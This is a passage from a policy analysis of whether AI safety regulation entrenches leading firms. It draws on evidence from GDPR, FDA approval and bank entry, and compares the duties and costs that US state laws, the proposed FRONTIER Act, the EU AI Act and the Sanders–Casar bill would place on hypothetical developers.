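The four models neither support nor refute the main charge against licensing, that it entrenches leading firms. None of them includes an authority that can refuse permission, or rival developers of different sizes who must pay the same fixed compliance cost. The nearest equivalent is Tsoy's minimum for the provider, which costs the same however many customers the provider has. Older work by Salop and his colleagues remains more useful on this question.

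Deliberate misuse is almost as rare in these models. Burnat and Davidson explicitly exclude it. Tsoy counts refusing to assist with misconduct as a form of safety, but treats failures as accidents that cost the builder money and leaves out catastrophic risks. In Laufer's model, customers pay for safety. But a person who loses their savings to a cloned-voice scam was never a customer of the company that made the voice model, and the fraudster, who was, would pay for less safety. Without regulation, companies have little reason to invest in preventing such harms, so the level of safety is low. A safety floor backfires only when it is set below that level, so backfiring is a minor worry for rules against misuse. The larger problem is that companies get no commercial reward for this kind of safety, so liability or a strict floor would have to supply the incentive.

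The four main models also leave out timing. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead companies to deploy AI earlier than is good for society, and that companies may also delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled companies racing towards advanced AI, and UChicago News describes their work in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. If competition itself makes companies careless, a rule that makes entry easier could reduce safety even if newcomers had to meet the same standard as everyone else. The four main models can't show this effect because no company in them gains by being first.

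The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, and no one has measured the quantities needed to choose between the models. To start, Burnat and Davidson propose comparing incidents before and after a procurement requirement takes effect in comparable sectors that adopt it at different times. They also propose checking whether the gap between a vendor's reported results and independent ones narrows when outside researchers gain new access to a system, as it should if the model is right.

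Laufer's result would be harder to test. A study of one sector where the law binds only application builders would probably not show model makers doing less safety work, even if the theory were correct, because the same general-purpose model serves hospitals, banks and schoolchildren. A rule for medical software gives the model's maker little reason to cut safety work that all its other customers still pay for. The effect should appear only when builders in most sectors come under a duty at about the same time and the model makers do not.

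## Natural experiments in other regulated industries

Governments regulated privacy, medicine and banking well before AI, and economists have measured what happened to small firms and newcomers afterwards. The best of these studies are natural experiments, in which a rule takes effect on a known date or covers some products but not similar ones. Each relies on an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, which is usually the weakest part of the study because most industries are also changing for other reasons when a law takes effect.

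### Websites and their suppliers

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. The law limits how companies collect and share personal data, covers companies anywhere that serve people in the EU, and allows fines of up to 4% of global revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how the law affected the vendors that supply websites with advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. A website connects each visitor's browser to its vendors, so an outsider can see which vendors the site uses. They scanned more than 27,000 popular sites through a French internet connection, once just before enforcement began and 13 times between then and December.

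A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and small vendors lost more than large ones. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Both values are low because they treat advertising, video hosting and all other vendor services as one market. In audience measurement, where Google Analytics dominates, the index was already above 4,100 and rose 6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

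Website operators chose the vendors in this case, whereas critics usually attribute such results to fixed costs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that operators may have preferred large vendors because they had better products or complied better with the law, which reduced the operators' own legal risk. Exempting small vendors would not have helped much, since operators would still have worried about being fined themselves. A hospital choosing between OpenAI and a start-up would be in the same position if the law made the hospital liable for the model's mistakes. Coverage thresholds, the standard reply to the entrenchment claim, would not reduce that liability.

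The large vendors' gain was brief in most of the market. By December, overall concentration was within 1% of its starting level, although advertising was still 6% more concentrated. One reason may be that regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites could resume using vendors they had dropped without being punished. If so, the rebound is weak evidence about the effects of a law that is enforced. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, so ordinary growth could account for part of the rebound.

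Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of websites to compare against, because sites outside the EU also changed their behaviour. Their short-run estimate is still fairly convincing, because three quarters of the drop came within days of the deadline, and concentration rose 19% among vendors likely to use personal data but only 6% among the rest.

### Apps that never appeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2018, the number of available apps had fallen by about a third. The apps that left had together held only about 3% of the market.

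The 47% fall in new apps after the law took effect matters more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total, so developers evidently can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they could, the extra cost would mainly have discouraged apps that few people wanted. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. For comparison, the share of new apps asking for privacy-sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%, and part of that decline had begun before the law.

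The main rival explanation for the spike in exits is that Google was removing apps that broke its policies, as it did with more than 700,000 in 2017. Janßen and colleagues reply that Google's crackdowns came long before or long after the spike, and that entry to Apple's store also fell by half. But the Apple figures cover only entry, so they don't settle what caused the exits. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did between 38% and 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law reached developers everywhere, but it could equally be a sign that something else was happening worldwide.

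Two further findings suggest that the GDPR was at least part of the cause. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none (30% against 16%). In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law probably reduced entry, but 47% is an upper-end estimate of the reduction. The study also counts apps rather than companies, so it is stronger evidence of harm to newcomers than of gains for large firms.

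### Drugs and medical devices

Drug approval is the closest precedent for licensing AI models. In 1962 Congress required drug makers to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and removed the 180-day limit on reviews by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

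To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948–62 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. Extended past 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law. An equation based on 15 annual observations is weak evidence on its own. Chemists may instead have used up the easy discoveries, but that should have hurt British drug makers too, and the number of new drugs in the United States went from 1.13 times the British number in 1960–61 to about half of it in 1966–71.

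Peltzman put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, without counting any gain in safety. The article counts drugs and contains little about which firms made them, but one series is relevant to competition. The number of "other new drugs", mostly new combinations but also copies that new manufacturers sold under their own brands, fell from 298 a year to 94. Smaller American companies in particular stopped discovering and developing new drugs in the years after 1962.

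A recent study, *Peltzman Revisited*, found that significantly more companies entered the market and prices fell after a 2017 law lowered the barriers to making generic drugs. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) had a better comparison than most studies because the FDA loosened its requirements for some established types of medical device and not for others. More firms entered the markets for the deregulated devices, procedures that used them became cheaper, and innovation rose most among small firms and those with little regulatory experience. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Rogers adds that deregulation can even improve safety.

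These results are good evidence that requiring approval keeps small firms out, but weak evidence that a new technology doesn't need approval. The FDA chooses which devices to deregulate, and it presumably picks those with a well-understood record, which no frontier AI model has.

Approval can also burden the leader more than its followers. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device with later entrants. The pioneers waited 7.2 months (34%) longer, which implies waits of about 28 months for pioneers and 21 for later entrants. Stern estimated the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

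Stern's evidence points to uncertainty about what the regulator would require as the reason for the difference between first and later applicants. The first applicant has to resolve that uncertainty, and later ones don't. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. In an AI licensing system, OpenAI or Anthropic would often be the first to apply with a new capability, and their followers would apply after the agency had worked out its tests.

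Small firms may respond by never going first. Companies short of money were 25–52% less common among pioneers than among followers, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Contrary to Stern's findings, earlier studies of drugs had found that early movers got an advantage from the regulator. Whether approval favours pioneers therefore depends partly on the agency, which could spare them some of the delay by publishing its requirements early.

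### New banks after the financial crisis

In the United States, founders opened more than 100 new banks a year before the 2008 financial crisis and almost none in the years after. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, modelled decisions to open banks since 1976 and estimated that at least three quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation. Critics of regulation often blame the decline on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened the rules for banks.

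Opening a bank had become a bad investment because low interest rates narrow the gap between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays depositors, and a weak economy reduces demand for loans. Likewise, if fewer companies start training large models after an AI law takes effect, the cause could be chip prices or investor sentiment rather than the law.

### Which firms spend most on compliance

Fixed compliance costs burden small firms most, but lawmakers often exempt those firms from the rules. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the combined effect of fixed costs and exemptions. They scored 19,636 job tasks by how much each involves obeying government rules, then used 2002–2014 wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces to calculate the share of payroll each firm spent on such work. The average was 1.3% on a narrow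 definition and 3.3% on a broad one that includes tax.

The smallest firms spent the smallest share of their payroll on compliance. Firms with about 500 employees spent the largest share, 47% higher than that of the smallest firms and 18% higher than that of the largest, so the largest firms' share was about a quarter higher than the smallest firms'. Trebbi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared firms within the same industry.

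Exemptions explain much of the rise up to 500 employees. Beyond that size, firms hire specialists who do the work more cheaply per employee, and the share falls. Trebbi and colleagues considered whether inspectors leave small firms alone, but found no evidence that this played a sizeable role.

The smallest firms therefore don't bear the heaviest compliance burden in the American economy as a whole, at least in running costs. The study covers only existing firms, so it misses companies whose founders gave up because of the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them. It also doesn't measure that cost separately. The peak in the burden among mid-sized firms is the more worrying result for entrenchment. A firm with 500 employees has outgrown its exemptions but can't yet spread its costs as the largest firms do, and a serious challenger to an industry's leaders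 has to pass through that stage.

### Rules that help newcomers

Regulation can also make buyers more willing to try an unknown company. The economic historian Marc Law points out that consumers often can't judge the quality of food and drugs for themselves.

Stents, the tubes that hold open a blocked artery, show both this benefit and the barrier to entry. The United States required a large randomised trial, while the EU often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group. American doctors could choose from 11 stents and European doctors from 39, according to a summary on an LSE blog. Four fifths of the products sold in the EU never reached the United States, though they made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. The remaining products reached European doctors almost a year before American doctors.

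In return, American doctors knew much more about the stents they had. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) found patterns consistent with valuable learning from the stricter American requirements. Better information benefits patients. It could also help an unknown manufacturer with a good stent win over doctors who would otherwise stay with a familiar brand, but far fewer products entered the stricter market.

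Peltzman had considered the same possibility for drugs. If independent certification had made doctors trust new drugs more, demand might have risen by more than the cost of compliance, and companies would have introduced more drugs after 1962. Instead, they introduced fewer, and there was no strong evidence that each new drug sold better than before. Trust may well reduce how much approval requirements deter entry, but it did not outweigh their cost in either the drug or the stent market.

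Among newcomers, the clearest winners were companies that sold compliance services. Websites more than doubled their use of privacy-compliance vendors in the six months after the GDPR, though from a tiny base. Unclear rules can also help start-ups. People interviewed for *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, said that regulatory uncertainty made big drug companies cautious and left more of the field to start-ups. One start-up's chief executive had heard from others that it was best to avoid heavily regulated routes. These start-ups entered the market by avoiding the regulator, so their success is little evidence that the rules made anyone safer. Similarly, in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, a newcomer gains because the incumbent faces closer scrutiny.

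### An FDA for AI

Several 2023 licensing proposals used the FDA as their model. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked what makes the FDA's system workable and whether AI has the same features. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto, so the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The two powers strengthen each other. A company tests more carefully when it needs the results to get permission, and most of its costs come from the tests rather than the decision.

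For this to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product, know who is making it and verify that the tests took place, and the tests must measure the relevant risk. A drug is a specific molecule, and toxicologists have decades of data on what drugs do to the liver. An AI model changes whenever someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data) or connects it to new tools, and it is hard to say when the result counts as a new product.

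The dangers of AI are also harder to list in advance, let alone assign probabilities to. A failed drug does no harm on the shelf, but a thief can use an AI model that its developer never released. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, though they think regulators and researchers might overcome both with time. The FDA took decades to acquire its powers. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from sale before it had any general power to block new ones.

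Even the FDA struggles to make companies keep their promises after it approves a drug. Companies had committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later. The agency has more leverage before approval, because a drug company will need its permission again for the next product. An AI developer that releases a new model every few months would have the same reason to stay on good terms with a licensing agency.

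Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval regulation may depend partly on an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. An agency can watch a handful of AI laboratories much more easily than hundreds, and large companies have the staff to produce the paperwork it needs. This is awkward for supporters of licensing who worry about entrenchment, because the agency would have a practical reason to prefer few developers even if no company lobbied it.

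*Certified Safe* bases its plan for AI mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training any model above a computing threshold. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. In aviation, Boeing and Airbus make most large airliners, although the cost of developing an airliner could explain that even without certification.

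The plan lists the loss of American innovation among its main challenges, and Salvador, its author, proposes subsidies for entrants. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested something similar for small firms. A subsidy would directly reduce the cost of tests and paperwork, but it wouldn't shorten a 7.2-month delay, overturn a refusal or persuade a nervous hospital to buy from a start-up. It could also be expensive if the agency had to fund a full set of experiments for every applicant. The government would therefore have to choose which entrants to help, and established companies would have a strong incentive to lobby over that choice.

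### What carries over to AI

Size exemptions carry over best to AI. Trebbi and colleagues' results suggest that lawmakers can protect small firms from running costs, and an AI law can do this by exempting firms below a threshold for revenue or computing power. Headcount would be a bad threshold, since a company with a few hundred employees may be training some of the world's most capable models. An AI law should also phase in its duties above the threshold, or it will put its heaviest relative burden on companies that have just become large enough to compete.

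Delay would hurt AI companies more than device makers. Stern's 7.2 months is 16% to 21% of the roughly three to four years that a pioneering device can expect to have the market to itself. If an AI developer's lead lasts only a year, the same delay would use up 60% of it. In Europe, where newer rules have lengthened device approvals, the claim that delay reduces innovation rested until recently mostly on companies' own accounts. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports a new economic model in which longer assessments discourage development by using up the patent term.

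AI companies depend less on patents, so the effect of a required delay on competition is harder to predict. If only the leading developer has to wait to release a model, its rivals catch up. If all developers wait equally long, the leader keeps its place, and the companies most likely to fail are those that need sales from the new model to survive.

The studies of websites and apps covered thousands of vendors and millions of products, but only a few companies train frontier models. With barely one serious entrant a year, a 47% fall in entry at the frontier would be impossible to measure. The app results apply better to the many small companies that build products on other firms' models. A law that put heavy duties on those companies could prevent a lot of useful products without anyone noticing.

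Open-weight models have no close equivalent in medicine. A regulator can stop a factory from making more of a dangerous drug, but it can't recall a model file that people have already copied, so approval is less effective against misuse.

Generic drugs are the closest comparison for competition, because both generics and fine-tuned open-weight models let smaller firms build on someone else's expensive research. The 2017 change in the rules for generics brought in more competitors, so AI regulation's effect on competition would depend largely on whether the regulator required full new approval for every modified version of a model or accepted most of the tests on the original.

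## AI laws and bills: whom they bind and what they cost

Unlike drug makers, developers of frontier AI don't need permission under American law to train or release a model. California, New York and Illinois instead require them to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The objection to licensing, the strongest part of the entrenchment claim, therefore applies mainly to bills that Congress has not passed.

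### Three state laws and a $500 million line

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 follow on January 1, 2027. All three laws put their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California and Illinois, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimated that the California law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

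The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version slightly older than the signed law, places more duties on frontier developers with higher revenue. A developer below the revenue threshold must publish a short report with each new model, including facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 72 hours. A developer above the threshold must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise the risks of its internal use of models every three months, register with the state and pay for an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that California and New York require no such audit. The framework and audit duties in Illinois begin only in 2028, according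 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

These duties concern a narrow class of harm. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. Voice-cloning fraud is far outside that definition and is covered by other laws, so its continuation is not evidence that the frontier laws have failed.

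The revenue test counts affiliates' revenue. A carmaker with $100 billion in sales would face all the duties as soon as it trained one frontier model, while an independent lab with a billion dollars from investors and few customers would face very few. The test is therefore easier on start-ups than on large companies from other industries, which may be the most credible challengers to OpenAI and Google.

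### The federal bill's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said it covers only a "handful of companies" and leaves start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, ten House members from both parties were still pressing their leaders to move faster on pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

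The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of those below it:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | A published safety framework; registration and a fee; an annual audit; quarterly reports on internal use |
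| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The thresholds cover revenue and spending over the same 36 months, so the large tier begins at an average of $16.7 million in revenue a year. Over the same period, the states' revenue threshold is 30 times higher. But a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a lab that spends $3 billion on research and sells nothing stays in the bottom tier, however dangerous its unreleased model is.

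In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether a company followed its own framework, while a verifier judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Only the very large companies need a verifier's assessment, so a company in the middle tier could write an undemanding framework, follow it and pass its audit. The government would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, which would limit the problem if the requirements were demanding.

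Under this bill, the government licenses verifiers but does not license developers. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its fee before it trains or runs a frontier model, but the registration section gives officials no power to reject a proper filing. Apart from emergency orders, the barrier to entry is therefore mostly paperwork.

### The lower computing line in Europe and in the proposed ban

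The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then test for and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whatever the company's revenue. These duties resemble the American ones, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU law with the California and New York laws as systems of self-assessment and disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that similar disclosures in Europe go to regulators instead of the public.

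Europe helps small firms in other ways, such as simpler documents and priority access to supervised testing. For most violations, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending much of this relief to companies with up to 750 employees and delaying the rules for high-risk uses. The extension would soften the kind of rise in burden that Trebbi and colleagues found among American firms with around 500 employees.

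Sanders and Casar also chose 10²⁵ operations for their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

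The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would require developers to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is the full licensing system that critics fear. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November 2026, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

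### Four developers under the rules

Four hypothetical developers serve as examples. A start-up with $10 million in annual revenue adapts other companies' models. A challenger has trained its own model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and over the past three years it has taken in $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI. A leader has $60 billion in annual revenue and spends far more than $10 billion on AI. A foreign lab with $200 million in annual revenue gives away the weights of a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

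| Developer | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | None | None | Duties for high-risk uses, with relief | No fine-tuning of covered models during the pause |
| Challenger | Short reports | Framework, registration, annual audit | Systemic-risk duties | No new covered models during the pause, then a charter |
| Leader | Framework and registration, plus an audit in Illinois | The challenger's duties plus a licensed verifier | Systemic-risk duties | No new covered models during the pause, then a charter |
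| Foreign open-weight lab | None | None | Systemic-risk duties | Approval before new models enter the US market |

The challenger's position changes most between state and federal law. Its revenue averages $20 million a year, 4% of the states' threshold, so their framework and audit requirements don't apply to it. But it falls well within the federal bill's large tier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and this clause is aimed at the three state laws. The bill would therefore replace the leader's three sets of state duties with one heavier federal set, and the challenger would need an audited safety programme instead of a few short reports.

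The same penalty would also hurt the challenger more than the leader. Any frontier developer that violates the bill's transparency section could owe up to $1 million a day per violation. At the maximum, one violation lasting thirty days would cost the challenger $30 million, which is half of what it took in over three years. The leader earns $30 million in four and a half hours. A court could set a lower penalty for a small company, but a cautious investor would still ask about the maximum.

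Even the start-up's exemption depends on how courts read one clause. Both the Illinois text and the federal bill count the operations used in the original training run and in any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a start-up lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, the operations used to train the original might seem to count towards the start-up's total. But the definition of a frontier developer covers those who themselves train with that much computing power, which suggests that the start-up is exempt. European guidance treats a company as the new provider only if its modification takes more than a third of the original computing power. American lawmakers could remove the doubt with a similar rule.

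### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates concern the EU rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated the costs for the European Commission by multiplying the hours each duty would take by wages. It put the cost of setting up a new quality-management system at €193,000 to €330,000. Mueller (2021) used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* to conclude that a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system.

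Both sides had an interest in the result. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and Mueller wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of a foundation partly funded by technology companies. Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) of CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the high figures fit only a firm that starts with none of the required practices. Many start-ups are in that position, so €400,000, or 4% of turnover for the firm in the estimate, is a plausible upper figure for some of them but a poor average. The estimate covers rules on uses, which apply directly to small firms, and is little guide to the cost of rules for frontier developers.

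A rough calculation is more useful than the European figures for estimating the cost of the frontier duties. If a framework, risk assessments and reports require ten full-time specialists at $400,000 each, and an audit costs another $1 million, the total is $5 million a year, or $15 million over three years. For the challenger, this is a quarter of its revenue but 1.25% of its AI spending. If the leader's duties cost ten times as much, it pays $50 million a year, or 0.08% of its revenue.

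Spending is the better measure of whether the cost would keep the challenger out, because investors funding most of that $1.2 billion are unlikely to withdraw over $15 million. LawAI, a legal research organisation, made a similar point in comments on a draft report to California. It was more concerned about limits on innovation where many small start-ups are trying out AI in fields such as healthcare than where a few large companies receive big, stable investments.

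A company that grows past a threshold faces a sudden change. Under the federal bill, it would have 90 days after it qualifies to publish a framework, register and retain an auditor, though no developer would have to comply until a year after enactment. Officials would check the totals every month. A lab approaching $50 million in three-year revenue could briefly put off these duties by delaying a product launch, but the saving of perhaps $5 million a year is too small to justify turning customers away for long.

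### Whether the exemptions spare start-ups

Start-ups reply that they pay even when a law exempts them, because suppliers pass their costs on. The price increase would be tiny. If the leading supplier spread $50 million in compliance costs evenly over $60 billion of sales, a start-up that spends $2 million a year on access to models would pay about $1,700 more. The supplier may also require identity checks, limit what customers may build or release models later. A two-month delay would matter much more than the $1,700 to a start-up whose product depends on a new model.

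Whether the complaint about conflicting state laws is justified depends on which laws it concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three frontier laws as largely harmonised and, in practice, a national standard. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork". Both accounts come from law firms that sell compliance advice, so neither firm has a reason to make the laws look easy to comply with. The three laws have nearly identical size thresholds but differ in details such as the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California.

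These differences don't matter to the $10 million start-up, because none of the three laws applies to it. The rules that do apply cover particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or medicine, and may well vary from state to state. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of these rules in place, because its preemption clause preserves state regulation of companies that deploy AI. A start-up that supports the bill to escape fifty sets of rules would therefore get little relief.

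The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. The Illinois law requires auditors to have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier-model safety, and bars them from having a financial interest in the company they examine. Many of these experts work for the companies that need auditing. A California State Assembly committee delayed the audit requirement in an earlier version of SB 53 until 2030 to give what it called a "nascent industry" time to grow. The final California law has no audit requirement, while Illinois will require audits from 2028.

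Demand for outside AI auditors is already rising without a law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The government is due to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The Accord imposes no duties on start-ups or other challengers, so it can't entrench the signatories through compliance costs. It could still hurt challengers indirectly if the six companies hire most of the competent auditors first.

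The federal bill allows for this shortage in the largest companies' duty to retain a licensed verifier, which begins only a year after the government has licensed one with room for a client. It makes no such allowance for the annual audit, which the challenger also needs, so the challenger would be breaking the law through no fault of its own if every competent auditor were busy. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on the number and capacity of licensed verifiers and on barriers to entering that market. Extending the capacity condition to annual audits would be a simple improvement, though it would also let weaker oversight last longer.

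The bottom tier will also grow. Brookings wrote that no existing model reached California's computing threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed it and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. This would let them keep small developers exempt as training gets cheaper, but not extend the law to a dangerous model trained with computing below the threshold.

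### Powers to block a model

Delay is usually more expensive for a challenger than paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. If both orders ran their full length, the hypothetical challenger, which spends $400 million a year on AI, would spend about $148 million during the 135 days, nearly 30 times its annual compliance bill. It would have nothing new to sell in that time, though some of the money would still pay for useful research.

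Even so, the bill protects challengers better than a licensing system does. A model is legal until the Secretary finds otherwise in writing, and the Secretary has to justify the order at any hearing. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the developer would need approval first, so an overworked agency could keep a competitor out by not reaching its application. If the new department could review 20 models a year and 60 were waiting, a challenger at the end of the queue would wait three years and might run out of money before then.

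Other proposals fall between these two. Senate negotiators have considered imposing a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and letting the government block releases, though a company could challenge a block in court. Their draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, but they had not published a text as of September. The effect on competition would depend on whether developers had to wait for a decision or could release a model unless the government objected by a deadline, which would limit how long they waited.

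Dario Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) covers frontier labs and includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, also suggests that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Like other required delays, this would help followers catch up only if they didn't have to wait as long.

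The Trump administration has moved away from compulsory approval. According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. The objection to approval queues is therefore a good argument against particular bills, but it doesn't apply to the rules American start-ups face now.

### Whether a pause freezes the ranking

A limit on training can protect the leaders or help their followers, depending on where lawmakers set it. If a leader's latest model used 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a follower's used 10²⁶, and each company quadruples its computing power every year, the follower is one year behind. Under a legal cap of 10²⁷ operations, the leader would reach the limit in about eight months and the follower in about twenty. From then on, they would train at the same scale, and the leader's remaining advantages would come from its customers, products and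 research quality.

The Sanders–Casar pause would limit training to 10²⁵ operations, well below the frontier. Companies could apparently keep selling covered models already on the market, but competitors could not train new ones above the limit. A company with a 10²⁶ model would therefore have used at least ten times as much computation to train it as any new competitor could use. More efficient training would shrink that advantage. If efficiency improved as fast as it did for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019, a new model just under the limit would match the older 10²⁶ model in a little over four years. Progress with language models may be faster, but the new department could also change the threshold every year.

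The pause would also hurt the start-up in the table, even though it is exempt from every frontier duty in the other American rules. The start-up fine-tunes a covered model as part of making its products, which the pause would forbid, while larger companies that sell finished services could keep selling them. This is the clearest case of entrenchment in any of these bills. Lawmakers could greatly reduce it by letting companies fine-tune models that are already public, though this would carry some risk because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

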